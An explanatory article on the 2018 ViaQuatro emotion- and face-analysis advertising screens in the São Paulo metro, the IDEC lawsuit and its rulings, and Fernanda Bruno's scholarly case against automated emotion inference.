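# Fernanda Bruno on facial and emotion recognition, and the ViaQuatro case in the São Paulo metro

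## The 2018 advertising screens and what they measured

In April 2018 ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, announced that it was putting screens and cameras on platform doors at three stations (Luz, Paulista and Pinheiros). The screens showed advertisements and service notices. Software connected to the cameras counted the people who looked and estimated their age, gender and mood. The consumer institute IDEC sued ViaQuatro the same year and won, and in 2023 an appeal court raised the damages to R$500,000 (IDEC, 2023). Fernanda Bruno, a surveillance scholar in Rio de Janeiro, has argued since 2018 against the wider practice of automatically extracting emotional data.

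ViaQuatro holds a 30-year concession from the state of São Paulo, signed on 29 November 2006. It operates the line and supplies its trains, signs and data network, according to the World Bank (2019). It also sells advertising in the stations. A glass barrier separates the platform from the track, and its doors open only when a train has stopped behind them. Passengers wait in front of these doors, so the doors are attractive places for a screen.

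IDEC, the Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor, brought a public civil action, a type of Brazilian lawsuit that lets an association or public body defend the rights of a group. Bruno was not a party to it. According to the author page *Fernanda Bruno* in Internet Policy Review, Bruno is an associate professor of communication and culture at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ), directs the research laboratory MediaLab.UFRJ, and is a founding member of LAVITS, a Latin American network for the study of surveillance, technology and society. The entry *Fernanda Glória Bruno* in the Brazilian research database BrCris also lists a post in the university's Institute of Psychology and a 2013 book on surveillance, technology and subjectivity, *Máquinas de ver, modos de ser* ("machines for seeing, ways of being").

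### From camera image to audience statistics

The software came from AdMobilize, a Miami company that called itself the "Google of the real world". According to Ramos and Dugnani's *Território Marcado* (2020), which draws on reporting by The Intercept, the company charged per face or per look. This pricing was modelled on web advertising, where advertisers pay for each click. A poster on a platform gets no clicks, so its owner has little idea who noticed it, but a camera can count faces or looks instead. In a 2016 release, AdMobilize described a trial on Avenida Paulista, a main avenue in São Paulo, and a plan to put its sensors on up to 3,000 screens in Brazilian buses, bus stations and metro stations.

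The fullest account of the processing comes from AdMobilize's FAQ, which ViaQuatro submitted to the court. The digital-rights organisation Access Now examined it in an expert opinion critical of the system. The camera filmed the area in front of the screen, and the software searched the image for faces. Each passing face counted as an "impression". An impression became a "view" if the face was turned to within about five degrees of the sensor and the person's attention lasted more than half a second. The software estimated age, gender and emotion only for views.

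To make those estimates, the software located about 80 points on the face and converted them into binary numbers. *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* (Teofilo, Kurtz and colleagues, 2019), an opinion that IDEC filed in the lawsuit, described the result as a mathematical model of the face. Software can compare the position of the mouth in such a model with what it treats as a smile, or the position of the eyebrows with what it treats as surprise or disapproval.

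ViaQuatro and AdMobilize described the emotion categories differently. Harald Zwetkoff, ViaQuatro's president, told the urban-affairs site CityLab that the doors sorted reactions into four moods (happy, unsatisfied, surprised or neutral). AdMobilize's document listed seven labels (angry, happy, calm, sad, neutral, surprised and disgust). In METRO Magazine's *AI-powered tech tracks passengers' response to ads on Brazil subway* (2018), AdMobilize's chief executive, Rodolfo Saccoman, named four expressions close to Zwetkoff's, "among others". ViaQuatro may have used a reduced set or merged several labels under "unsatisfied".

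Age has the same problem. AdMobilize listed four groups, from young to senior. The state public prosecutor's office, the Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo (2018), summarised ViaQuatro's May 2018 press release in an opinion for the court. According to the release, the system used a person's height to judge whether they were a child, a young person or an adult. The system determined gender from the shape of the face, and the only options were male and female.

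AdMobilize put its accuracy at 80% for emotion and 80 to 90% for gender. ViaQuatro was selling the product to advertisers, but its lawyers later told the court that all the estimates were of "low precision", and offered this as a sign that the data could not identify anyone.

In the last step, a program called MATRIX sent its results to a server, and the totals appeared on an online dashboard. ViaQuatro's written defence, which the trial judge quoted in the ruling of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), listed the data the doors produced: counts of people and views, length of stay, attention time, gender, age group, emotion, peak viewing hours and the distance at which the sensor detected people. An advertiser could use these figures to compare stations or times of day. AdMobilize also promoted its product as a way to change advertisements according to the audience's age, gender or mood.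 ViaQuatro's own announcement referred more vaguely to strategies "for specific audiences".

### One passenger, four operations

Much of the later argument was about terms, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose Ana, a 40-year-old passenger, is waiting at Pinheiros with sore feet. She glances for two seconds at an advertisement for cold medicine.

The software first detects that the camera image contains a face and locates it in the image, a step called face detection. This step does not depend on whose face it is, and from it alone the advertiser would learn only that somebody had walked by.

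Next the software classifies Ana as "adult" and "female". This step, called facial categorisation, requires measurements of her particular face but not her name.

The corners of her mouth are turned down, so the software also labels her "unsatisfied". This is emotion inference. AdMobilize claimed to detect emotions, but Access Now objected that software can detect only the configuration and movements of a face, and has to infer the emotion from them. Ana's case shows why the choice of word matters: the advertiser's statistics now include one adult woman who disliked the cold medicine, when what she disliked was standing up. (Whether faces reveal emotions at all is a further dispute.)

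For facial recognition, the software would also have to compare Ana's face with stored faces, such as the photographs in a police database, to find out or confirm who she is. ViaQuatro said that its doors never did this, and neither IDEC's experts nor Access Now produced evidence that they had. The critics argued only that the doors captured enough to make recognition possible. Teofilo and colleagues worried about the risk that someone might combine measurements of a face with the time and place of capture, or with the database of the city's transport card.

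Definitions of facial recognition vary. A technical note from the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024) separates it from face detection, but includes systems that make predictions from faces as well as systems that identify people. Access Now likewise treated categorisation as a subtype of recognition, so it called the company's denial misleading. The denial may well have been accurate in the narrow sense of identifying a person. But ViaQuatro's other claim, that the doors performed only face detection, was wrong under any of these definitions, because detection does not estimate age or mood.

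The publicity had described the system even more loosely. Announcing the launch, ANPTrilhos, the association of Brazilian passenger rail operators, said that the doors would "make a facial recognition" to analyse users' behaviour, and quoted ViaQuatro as saying that the screen could "read the emotions of the passenger". ViaQuatro said in an e-mail, which the prosecutor quoted, that the sensor "recognises the person" by analysing the shapes of face and body.

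### Scale and commercial terms

The installation was small, with twelve interactive doors across the three stations, according to ANPTrilhos. ViaQuatro's May release described one sensor for each pair of platform doors, so there may have been as few as six sensors. IDEC's complaint named seven stations, including República and Faria Lima, but the announcements and press reports of spring 2018 mention only the original three.

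Zwetkoff called the doors "part of an experimental project" that would run for one year with two exclusive advertisers. These were LG, the electronics company, which also provided the screens, and Hypera Pharma, a large Brazilian pharmaceutical company. AdMobilize's Saccoman expected the technology to spread "throughout the city's metro system over the next several years", according to Commercial Integrator's *AdMobilize Audience Analytics Solution Installed on Main Subway System* (2018). The cameras ran for only a few months. Ramos and Dugnani described the screens as switched off, with black tape over each lens.

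Sources differ on how many people passed the doors. In May 2018, ViaQuatro reported 700,000 passengers on the whole line each weekday, about half of whom entered through the three stations. AdMobilize said in its publicity that more than one million people travelled on the line every day. That figure looks like a forecast presented as fact, because in a press kit from about the end of 2018 ViaQuatro reported some 750,000 weekday passengers and expected one million only once all eleven stations were open.

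By ViaQuatro's figures, roughly 350,000 people a day used stations that had the doors. That is an upper limit on daily exposure at those doors and a poor guide to how many faces the software analysed, since most passengers would have boarded through other doors or never looked at a screen. The company's public statements in 2018 included no count of actual views.

### The company's case and the first objections

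ViaQuatro said the doors gathered statistics about crowds and nothing about individuals. Zwetkoff told CityLab that they did not perform "personal identification of the passengers", make recordings, keep images or compare one person's data with other records. AdMobilize described its product as anonymous by design. It also said nobody needed to tell passengers about the system, which did less than an ordinary security camera because it worked in real time and kept no recording.

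This argument has some merit. Line 4 already had more than 700 surveillance cameras, and a system that actually deletes its images leaves less for a thief or a curious employee to find. But a security camera is meant at least partly to protect the people it films, and it does not ordinarily estimate how they feel about a brand of medicine.

An expert whose report ViaQuatro submitted wrote that the program discarded the image and the facial points after finishing its calculations. Access Now replied that the program must have kept both until then, even if only briefly. Teofilo and colleagues added that the technical opinion ViaQuatro commissioned did not settle what reached AdMobilize's servers, because it relied on materials such as a data-flow diagram and a promotional video, both made by AdMobilize.

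The objections of May 2018 were simpler because critics had only a single press release, which gave few details and didn't mention privacy. Jacqueline Abreu, who coordinated work on privacy and surveillance at the independent research organisation InternetLab, told CityLab that the least a company could do was "to inform the people which are going to be affected by it". Abreu also wanted ViaQuatro to be clearer about how it handled the data, and asked what it was doing to prevent abuses, such as someone hacking the doors and starting to record passengers.

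Rafael Zanatta, digital rights coordinator at IDEC, objected to passengers having to give up personal information to catch a train, which he called "a completely unbalanced power relation". Making the cameras more secure would address much of Abreu's concern but not this objection.

### Brazilian data law in early 2018

When the doors went into service, Brazil had no general data protection law. The Marco Civil da Internet, a 2014 law on the rights of internet users, requires clear information about the collection of personal data and the user's express consent to it. Zanatta read that law as covering only people who use online services. Zanatta said "There is no applicable legislation" for someone filmed by a camera on a metro platform, who has not opened an app or accepted any terms of use.

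Other lawyers thought more of the existing law could apply. By September 2018 the state prosecutor was citing the consent rules of the same internet law against ViaQuatro, together with laws on access to information, credit records and the users of public services. Teofilo and colleagues counted about 40 Brazilian laws and regulations that touched on personal data. "Vacuum" may therefore be too strong a word, though Brazil lacked a single general rule that plainly applied to a camera in a public place.

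A bill to create such a rule was in Congress, and the lower house was due to vote on it within weeks. Zanatta said that companies were lobbying to remove biometric information, such as facial data, from the bill's category of sensitive data, which would have let them collect it without consent. The definition of sensitive data was the part of the bill that mattered most for the doors. The version Congress eventually adopted includes biometric data, as well as health, religion and ethnic origin, among others, but does not mention age, gender or emotion. Passengers' strongest claim to special protection would therefore rest much more on the measurement of their faces than on the software's guesses from those measurements.

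The bill became the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law, in August 2018 but took effect only in September 2020. IDEC could not wait for it in May 2018. Zanatta and colleagues there were already preparing a public civil action under the Consumer Protection Code of 1990, which gives consumers a right to clear information about a service and prohibits abusive commercial practices, including demanding a manifestly excessive advantage from the customer. The code applied to metro passengers, online or not, because they are consumers of a transport service.

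## The IDEC lawsuit and its rulings

IDEC filed its public civil action on 30 August 2018, about two weeks after Brazil adopted the LGPD. The case (no. 1090663-42.2018.8.26.0100) went to Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição of the 37th Civil Court in central São Paulo. According to Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation that later entered the case, IDEC asked for:

- an immediate stop to the sensors, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day ViaQuatro failed to comply
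- an order not to use passengers' biometric data without proof of their consent
- a tool that would let passengers find out how the doors used their data, and opt in if they wished
- compensation to passengers for the improper use of their image
- at least R$100 million in collective moral damages, which compensate a group for non-financial harm

IDEC's second and third requests would have let ViaQuatro keep analysing the faces of passengers who agreed to it, so IDEC was not asking the court to outlaw the technology.

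The complaint listed eight legal grounds, which the Ministério Público do Estado de São Paulo quoted in its opinion. Four came from the Consumer Protection Code. The others included the constitutional right to one's own image, the rights of children, and the LGPD, which was not yet in force.

### The injunction

The prosecutor, Eduardo Ulian, advised the judge on 13 September to grant an injunction. Ulian thought ViaQuatro's own press releases and e-mail were enough to show that it was collecting and processing personal data. Ulian also thought the company had disguised the camera, which sat in the advertising panel, where a passenger drawn to the advertisement would not notice it.

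The judge granted the injunction the next day, writing only that ViaQuatro seemed to be violating consumers' right to information, and that it was unclear what the images were for and how the data was handled. ViaQuatro had 48 hours to switch off the cameras. At IDEC's request, the judge then ordered the company to cover them with stickers, which would explain the black tape that Ramos and Dugnani described. By then the doors had been in service for about five months.

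ViaQuatro later asked to show advertisements on the screens again. The judge replied that the injunction had never prevented this, because it only barred the company from collecting information through the cameras. ViaQuatro could therefore keep selling advertising, but without measuring the audience.

### Compulsory market research

IDEC's argument began with the fact that passengers need the train. Line 4 has a single operator, so commuters who dislike ViaQuatro's methods cannot take a competitor's train along the same route. They have to walk up to the platform doors to board, whether or not there is a camera there. ViaQuatro had not told passengers about the cameras, so they had no chance to object, and the company could earn money from the results. IDEC's complaint called this a kind of automated market research "without the participant's authorisation".

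IDEC argued that ViaQuatro gained an excessive advantage, which the Consumer Protection Code forbids, by using passengers as unpaid research subjects when most of them had paid a fare to be there. Market researchers normally have to find volunteers, and they often pay them.

This argument holds even if the doors were as anonymous as ViaQuatro said. Passengers could decide to look away from the screens only if they knew about the camera, so the company could not have answered the argument by saying that nobody had to look and that the software estimated age, gender and emotion only for people who did.

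ViaQuatro answered that its concession allowed it to earn money from advertising, that the state authority had approved the doors, and that the income helped keep fares moderate. The prosecutor's office rejected all of this in a final opinion. It argued that a right to rent out advertising space did not include a right to survey the people standing in front of it, that the state could not give away citizens' fundamental rights by approving the doors, and that the profit went to ViaQuatro alone. It considered the gravest abuse to be that the survey was compulsory. The judge quoted the opinion with approval in the State of São Paulo Court of Appeals judgment of 7 May 2021, which is the trial ruling but carries the name of the state judiciary to which the trial court belongs.

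The state Public Defenders' Office joined IDEC as co-plaintiff, over ViaQuatro's objection. It made a similar argument, describing the doors as a systematic commercialisation of passengers.

### The argument about children

Instituto Alana took part as an amicus curiae, which advises the court without being a party to the case. Its petition relied on Article 227 of the Brazilian Constitution, which gives the rights of children "absolute priority". Alana read this as a fixed rule that would bar courts from weighing children's rights against a company's freedom to do business.

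The Consumer Protection Code prohibits advertising that takes advantage of a child's lack of judgement and experience. Alana cited the Federal Council of Psychology for the view that children do not understand the persuasive purpose of advertising until they are between 8 and 12 years old. Alana reasoned that if companies may not aim advertising at children, they may not use children's reactions to improve their advertising. ViaQuatro would have had difficulty claiming that the doors did not register children, because its own press release listed "child" among the age groups.

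The inference from the first prohibition to the second is debatable. The two exclusive advertisers sold electronics and medicines, and a child's glance at an advertisement for cold medicine wouldn't obviously help anyone sell to children.

Alana's point about consent is harder to answer. Children often use devices well, but they do not understand data processing well enough to decide whether to permit it. They also cannot change their faces if someone steals the measurements. Their limited understanding is a problem for IDEC's own proposal, since a ten-year-old can press "I agree" as easily as an adult.

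### Did the doors process personal data?

ViaQuatro based its defence on the difference between facial recognition and face detection, according to IRIS (2019), the research institute for which Teofilo and colleagues wrote their opinion. It told the court that the doors therefore processed no personal data. One of its experts, the Instituto Brasileiro de Peritos, wrote that the statistics were "born" anonymous and that the system did not collect biometric data even temporarily.

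Access Now replied in its 2020 opinion that this confused the product with the raw material. The totals on the advertiser's dashboard may have been anonymous, but the software had to analyse the faces of particular people to produce them. (A teacher who publishes only the class average has still read every pupil's exam.)

Access Now then argued that categorising a face is itself processing biometric data. It relied on a 2012 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection. The Working Party divided the process into three stages. In the first, enrolment, a system captures a face and extracts its features. In the second, it stores them as an image or as a reduced set of measurements called a template. In the third, matching, it compares the data with other data to identify a person, verify an identity, or assign the person to a category. The Working Party wrote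 that knowing who the person is is not important for categorisation. Its example was an advertising display that chooses advertisements by the viewer's age or gender, which is very close to what AdMobilize was selling.

Although a European advisory opinion does not bind a Brazilian court, Access Now cited it because ViaQuatro's side had claimed to comply with European law, which had also inspired the LGPD. But the LGPD treats biometric data as sensitive only "when connected to a natural person", so ViaQuatro could argue that momentary measurements that lead to no name are not connected to anyone. Access Now answered that an image of a face, together with the time and place of capture, is more than enough to identify someone, whether or not anyone had tried to.

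Access Now also said that emotion inference has no clear scientific basis, citing a 2019 review of the research by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. It responded to ViaQuatro's "low precision" argument by saying that an inaccurate system still processes people's faces, and that a wrong inference about someone's feelings is no less invasive than a correct one.

Its objection to the gender labels drew on *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) by Os Keyes, a researcher in human-computer interaction. Software that allows only "male" and "female" must misclassify every non-binary person, and Keyes found that it is especially likely to misclassify trans people. The accuracy AdMobilize claimed can therefore hide errors that mostly affect a minority. Keyes argues that better training data would not solve the problem, because the software would still assign people a gender without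 asking them.

Keyes gave the example of a trans man who walks towards a billboard and sees it switch to an advertisement for dresses. Access Now assumed that the interactive doors also chose advertisements this way. AdMobilize promoted such a feature, but ViaQuatro's defence described only audience statistics, and the judgment contains no finding that the doors changed their advertisements. If they did not, a misgendered passenger would never have learned of the label. The harm would be smaller than in Keyes's example, though one could still object to a transport company labelling people at all.

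### What the judge decided

No independent expert examined the doors for this case. ViaQuatro tried to introduce a report from another lawsuit, in which three individuals had sued the company and lost. The judge refused because IDEC and its allies had played no part in that lawsuit and so could not put questions to the expert. The expert had also tested identical equipment instead of the doors themselves. ViaQuatro could have requested a new examination, but it told the court that the necessary evidence was already on file.

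ViaQuatro lost the technical dispute because of this decision. In Brazilian civil procedure, a defendant must prove the facts it relies on to defeat a claim. ViaQuatro said in its defence that the doors produced statistics without storing images or recognising anyone, and the judge held that it had not proved this. The judge did not find that the doors had stored images or recognised anyone.

The judge added that ViaQuatro would have been liable even without facial recognition. The company admitted that it used images of passengers' faces for statistics, and nobody disputed that it had failed to tell them. This violated their rights to clear information and to protection from unfair commercial methods under the Consumer Protection Code, and their right to their own image under the Constitution and the Civil Code. Under the precedents of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest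 court for most non-constitutional matters, people whose images are published commercially without authorisation do not have to prove loss.

The LGPD was harder to apply because it came after the doors. The judge used it for the orders about future conduct. The judge wrote that facial recognition, "or even the mere facial detection", "seems to already touch the concept of biometric data". On this reading, the data were sensitive and ViaQuatro needed specific consent to process them.

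The judge went further here than Access Now, which had based its argument on categorisation. If detection alone is enough, a museum that uses a camera to count faces at its entrance might need every visitor's consent. The judge took the meaning of "biometric" from a 2019 decree that covers features, including the shape of the face, that might be collected for automated recognition, which ViaQuatro denied doing. The judge's use of "seems" suggests that the judge was not entirely sure of this step either. Consumer law and the right to one's image would probably have supported the result without this step.

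The judge agreed that children deserved special protection and noted that ViaQuatro had not specifically answered Alana's arguments, but the final order has no separate rule for children.

The judgment does not address Access Now's two other objections, which concerned whether software can infer emotions from faces and what binary gender labels do to trans and non-binary people. It mentions emotion and gender only as kinds of information that the doors collected. The judge declined to address the remaining arguments, reasoning that they could not change the outcome.

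### Consent instead of a ban

The judge ordered ViaQuatro not to collect images, sounds or other personal data through the equipment on Line 4 without passengers' prior consent. To resume collection, the company must also first give passengers clear and specific information.

The order applies to only one metro line, and consent would lift the prohibition. Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo* therefore overstated its scope by calling it a "ruling banning facial recognition technology in the São Paulo metro".

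In practice, the order may come close to banning doors like those used in 2018. A camera that films everyone on a platform captures passengers' faces before the system can check who has consented, and the system could check only by recognising them. ViaQuatro would need a different design, such as a screen whose camera stays off until a passenger presses a button.

The judge also distinguished the doors from security cameras, writing that a transport company may film passengers for their safety and has a duty to protect them. The ruling is therefore of limited help to opponents of facial recognition in security systems. Instituto Alana (2022) asked to join a separate suit against the state metro company over that use of the technology.

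### The damages and the appeal

IDEC had calculated the R$100 million it sought from the average number of passengers on Line 4, the ticket price and ViaQuatro's gross revenue. The judge considered this method reasonable, and ViaQuatro had not expressly challenged it. But the judge rejected the percentage that IDEC applied, called the total "extremely excessive" and awarded R$100,000.

The court set the lower sum partly because nobody had proved that ViaQuatro shared the images, stored them permanently or published them. It also reasoned that a payment of R$100 million might harm the service or raise future fares. The damages had to punish ViaQuatro and discourage other companies, but also be proportionate.

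The missing evidence about storage thus counted against ViaQuatro when the judge decided whether the company was liable, but in its favour when the judge decided how much it should pay. These decisions are consistent because ViaQuatro had to prove its defence, while IDEC had to show how serious the damage was. Still, the missing evidence made a large award unlikely.

The judge refused separate compensation for passengers because, in the judge's view, the request duplicated the collective damages and IDEC had offered no evidence of individual losses or of what ViaQuatro had earned from the images. Without a figure for those earnings, it is impossible to say whether the R$100,000 in damages exceeded them, which matters because the damages were meant to deter. Under the injunction, ViaQuatro would have faced a fine of the same amount for two days of disobedience.

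Both sides appealed. The São Paulo appeal court upheld ViaQuatro's liability on 10 May 2023 and raised the damages to R$500,000, according to IDEC's announcement two days later. IDEC reported that the court thought the compensation should be higher, but did not explain how the court set the new amount. Lucas Sammachi Fracca, IDEC's lawyer, repeated the 2018 argument and described the doors as "a kind of forced market research".

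The new sum was five times the first award but half a per cent of what IDEC had requested. Divided among the roughly 350,000 people who used the three stations each day, it comes to about R$1.43 per person, compared with R$286 under IDEC's request. The collective moral damages in this case go to the Fund for the Defence of Diffuse Rights, a public fund established under the law on public civil actions, rather than to passengers.

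IDEC noted in 2023 that ViaQuatro could still appeal. Such an appeal would ordinarily have gone to the STJ. The last ruling located is from May 2023, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the STJ ever received the case or whether ViaQuatro has paid.

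## Bruno's case against emotion inference

Fernanda Bruno's central questions are whether software can tell from a face how someone feels, and what such software does to people when it gets them wrong. The judge in the IDEC lawsuit could rule without considering the first. On 12 June 2018, about two months after ViaQuatro announced the interactive doors, Bruno published an article in the Brazilian newspaper Nexo titled, in translation, "The psychic economy of algorithms: when the laboratory is the world". Much of the later work is joint. Bruno developed the idea in a 2019 paper with Anna Bentes and Paulo Faltay, and supported a moratorium or ban in the 2024 paper with Faltay, Alice Lerner and Helena Strecker.

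Neither paper mentions ViaQuatro, nor does a chapter Bruno published alone in 2022. Searches found no comment by Bruno on the case, although they could have missed an interview or a newspaper article. As far as anyone can tell, applying these arguments to the doors therefore goes beyond what Bruno has said.

### The world as a laboratory

Bruno, Bentes and Faltay (2019), in *Economia psíquica dos algoritmos e laboratório de plataforma*, defined the psychic economy of algorithms as the scientific, economic and social investment in algorithms that capture, analyse and use psychological and emotional information from people's activity on digital platforms. Companies already recorded users' clicks, and now they also wanted to know the moods behind them. Facebook, for instance, added ways for users to report feelings it would otherwise have to infer: a Like button in 2009, a menu of more than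 200 feelings in 2013, and a set of reaction icons in 2016.

Bruno and her co-authors describe three layers of this economy (market, knowledge and control of behaviour), and one of their examples shows all three. In 2017 the press obtained a document in which two executives at Facebook's Australian branch told a large bank that the company could work out when young users felt anxious, defeated or like failures. The data covered about 1.9 million school students, 1.5 million university students and 3 million young workers. Facebook was using the information to impress a client (market) and claiming to know how a population felt (knowledge). An advertiser who knows when teenagers feel like failures can also choose that moment to sell them something (control).

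The authors call the place where these layers meet the "platform laboratory". Their main example is an experiment that Facebook published in 2014. For a week, the company altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users without telling them. When it cut positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1% and the share of negative words rose by 0.04%. When it cut negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07% and positive words rose by 0.06%.

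Bruno and colleagues thought these results were almost scientifically irrelevant. They were more interested in a side effect, that emotional posts of either kind made users more active, and in the experimenters' remark that small effects can have large consequences on a network of that size. They concluded that a platform can have effects even when it makes errors, because it can test, fail and adjust almost continuously.

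This is a good reason not to ignore a technology merely because it is inaccurate, but a weaker reason to think that a particular use harms anyone. A 0.1% drop in positive words is hard to call an injury, even across 700,000 people, and the clearer complaint is that nobody asked for their consent.

The doors only partly fit this picture, because the 2019 definition covers online platforms. But passengers on Line 4 were also unwitting research subjects, which is close to IDEC's complaint about compulsory market research. The main difference is that Facebook could act on its users through the same feed it was measuring. Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022), a case summary from Columbia University, says the plan was for the doors to show personalised advertisements. That would have let ViaQuatro do something similar, but the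 judge did not find that it had.

### From clicks to faces

In *Racionalidade algorítmica & subjetividade maquínica*, Bruno (2022) argued that data are never simply given and that someone has to manufacture them. The argument plays on the Portuguese word *dados*, which means both "data" and "given". Platforms concentrate on what people do because behaviour is easier to turn into data than thoughts or dreams. Bruno counted faces and voices among the newer sources of data. The chapter still described voice analysis as able to detect states such as anxiety, but by 2024 Bruno and the co-authors preferred the term "inference" to "detection".

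Their research group, MediaLab.UFRJ, has collected cases since 2018. The first systems it recorded relied mainly on clicks, likes and typing speed. Its 2024 survey found that companies were also starting to use bodily signals such as facial movements, eye movements and tone of voice. By this account, the ViaQuatro doors were early, since they already measured mouths and eyebrows in 2018.

*IA emocional e design capcioso* (Bruno, Faltay and colleagues, 2024) begins its case against these systems with the claim that emotional data are produced. A passenger's turned-down mouth becomes a record of "unsatisfied" only after someone has chosen a list of emotions and a rule for matching mouths to them. ViaQuatro's president named four moods and AdMobilize seven, so the same tired passenger might have been labelled "unsatisfied" on one list and "sad" on the other. Bruno and her colleagues add that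 emotions depend so much on culture, history and situation that nobody can write a universal list.

A measurement can be accurate even though people produce it. Degrees Celsius are a human invention, and doctors are right to trust a thermometer. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the software's categories don't match what people feel, which is a question for psychology.

### The evidence on faces

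The dominant model in the industry comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that a few basic emotions have the same facial expressions everywhere. In a study published in 1971, Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested this among the Fore of Papua New Guinea, who until then had little contact with outsiders. They told 189 adults and 130 children short stories, such as one about someone whose child has died, and asked them to pick the matching face from photographs. Adults chose from three faces, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. The Fore mostly chose the face Ekman's theory predicted, though the adults had trouble telling fear from surprise.

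Bruno and colleagues object that Ekman knew little of the Fore's language or culture. A bigger problem for systems like the ViaQuatro doors is that they do the reverse of what his experiment tested. The Fore were given a story and chose a posed face to match it, while the software has to infer a feeling from an unposed face without the story.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on that second task in 2019, in the article Access Now cited to the court. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face. Barrett has said that adults scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they are concentrating. Software that treats a scowl as anger would therefore miss most anger and label some people angry when they are not.

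Bruno and colleagues draw on two scholars of technology, Andrew McStay and Kate Crawford, to explain why the industry chose Ekman's model. The model gives engineers what they need to train computer vision: a short, fixed list of emotions that everyone supposedly shows in the same way. They can also apply it at scale. On this view, companies knew about the model's problems and used it anyway. This explains why the model spread, but the evidence that it is wrong has to come from work like Barrett's.

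The authors also cite a 2018 test by Lauren Rhue, who ran photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even after Rhue accounted for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Rhue did not know what the players felt, so the test measured a racial disparity, not overall accuracy. The products she tested are also old, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it was withdrawing emotion inference from its public face-analysis service.

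### Wrong labels with real effects

Better software would not fully address Bruno and colleagues' concerns, because they also worry about performativity, meaning that a classification can have effects whether or not it is accurate. If an employer's software labels a job applicant "angry", the applicant may be rejected even if they were not angry. Bruno and colleagues mention hiring, dismissal and the assessment of students as possible uses. They also point to a long history of using theories about the excessive or aggressive emotions of women and racialised groups to justify discrimination and violence against them.

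People may also adapt to the labels. The 2019 paper cites the artist and researcher Ruben van de Ven, who argued that emotion software defines what counts as "anger" or "sadness" more than it measures feelings, and so becomes a guide to how people should express themselves. For example, an applicant who knows that a camera is scoring cheerfulness will presumably smile more.

Bruno and colleagues also think that when software infers people's emotions, they lose the ability to negotiate the terms on which others judge them. A worker whose manager says "you seemed angry yesterday" can answer that they had a headache. It is much harder to argue with software that treats involuntary facial movements as evidence, especially if the worker does not know which movements it used or what they were supposed to mean.

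A public workshop in 2024 in Maré, a group of favelas in Rio de Janeiro, gave people some of that ability back. *Olhares insurgentes*, a 2026 article by Pecini, Pio and colleagues, describes how participants let computer-vision models estimate their age, emotion, gender and ethnicity, and then discussed the results and the models' biases. The workshop was an exercise in public education, and the article does not measure the models' accuracy. Unlike passengers on Line 4, the participants had agreed to take part and could see the software's estimates.

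Bruno and colleagues conclude that no legal condition or mechanism could give people enough protection or control. They therefore support calls for a moratorium or ban, which they say should cover security and technology companies' full range of AI, as well as work and education.

That conclusion is broader than the argument for it. The steps about labels and contestation are strongest against decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or stop in the street. A law could forbid those decisions and allow other uses. A defender of the conclusion could reply that such a law would be hard to enforce, since outsiders rarely know how a company reached a decision, but would need to show this separately for uses that involve no decision about a particular person.

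### What a defender could say about the doors

Advertising statistics are one such use. Defenders of the technology can cite Barrett's own finding that expressions and emotions are connected more than chance would predict. They can also cite a 2021 study in Nature by Alan Cowen and colleagues, who used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Sixteen kinds of facial expression tended to appear in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and about 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. The study linked expressions to situations and did not establish what anyone in the videos felt, but an average link may be enough for an advertiser.

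Suppose that 30% of viewers like one advertisement and 20% like another, and that the software sorts people into "pleased" and "not pleased" with the 80% accuracy AdMobilize claimed. If it misclassifies both groups at the same rate, it will report 38% for the first advertisement and 32% for the second. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, but the more popular advertisement still ranks first. Ana's sore feet would have little effect on this comparison either, as long as the company shows both advertisements to equally tired people.

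This defence assumes that errors fall evenly across groups. If the software reads Black faces as angrier, as Face++ did in Rhue's test, an advertisement will look less popular at a station with more Black passengers, and counting more faces will not correct this. Even so, the result would usually be a badly placed advertisement, and no passenger would lose a job over it. The argument from harmful decisions is therefore much weaker against the doors than against emotion inference by employers or the police.

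The argument about contestation applies oddly to Ana. By ViaQuatro's account, the system kept no record connected with her, so she could not have corrected her label even if she had known about it. But that anonymity also protected her, and she had little reason to contest a label that nobody would ever use against her.

### Consent or a ban

The court allowed ViaQuatro to resume collecting data if it informed passengers and obtained their consent. Bruno's reasoning implies that these conditions would not be enough, because a passenger who consents still cannot check the inference or change the categories, and her consent does not make the label "unsatisfied" more accurate.

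Consent is also a problem, because one person's consent can help a company make inferences about many others. The 2019 paper illustrates this with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy. About 270,000 people took a personality test on Facebook, and the company reached some 87 million profiles through their networks of friends. It looked for correlations between personality and online activity that it could use to predict the personalities of people who had never taken the test.

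Something similar would happen on Line 4 if a tenth of passengers agreed to the camera and advertisers used the results to choose what everyone saw. But ordinary surveys work like this too, and few people think a survey needs permission from those who did not take part. If passengers could really refuse, and nobody used the results to make decisions about individuals, the case for banning such a screen would be weak. It would have to rest on the claim that even voluntary use makes a dubious science seem normal.

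Bruno and colleagues also distrust the idea of the consumer on which consent is based. They cite research by Anthony Nadler and Lee McGuigan on digital marketing firms, which tell regulators that users rationally and knowingly trade their data for relevant offers, but sell clients techniques based on the assumption that users are predictably irrational.

The authors also reject the conclusion that people are helpless and need protection. They warn that regulation tends to treat people as either fully autonomous, free of all influence, or permanently vulnerable. In their view, neither kind of person exists, because people are always forming themselves through their relations with others and with technology. They quote Freud's remark that the ego is not master in its own house. They find it more useful to ask which influences people want to build together, which they see as a collective task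 that no law can settle for good.

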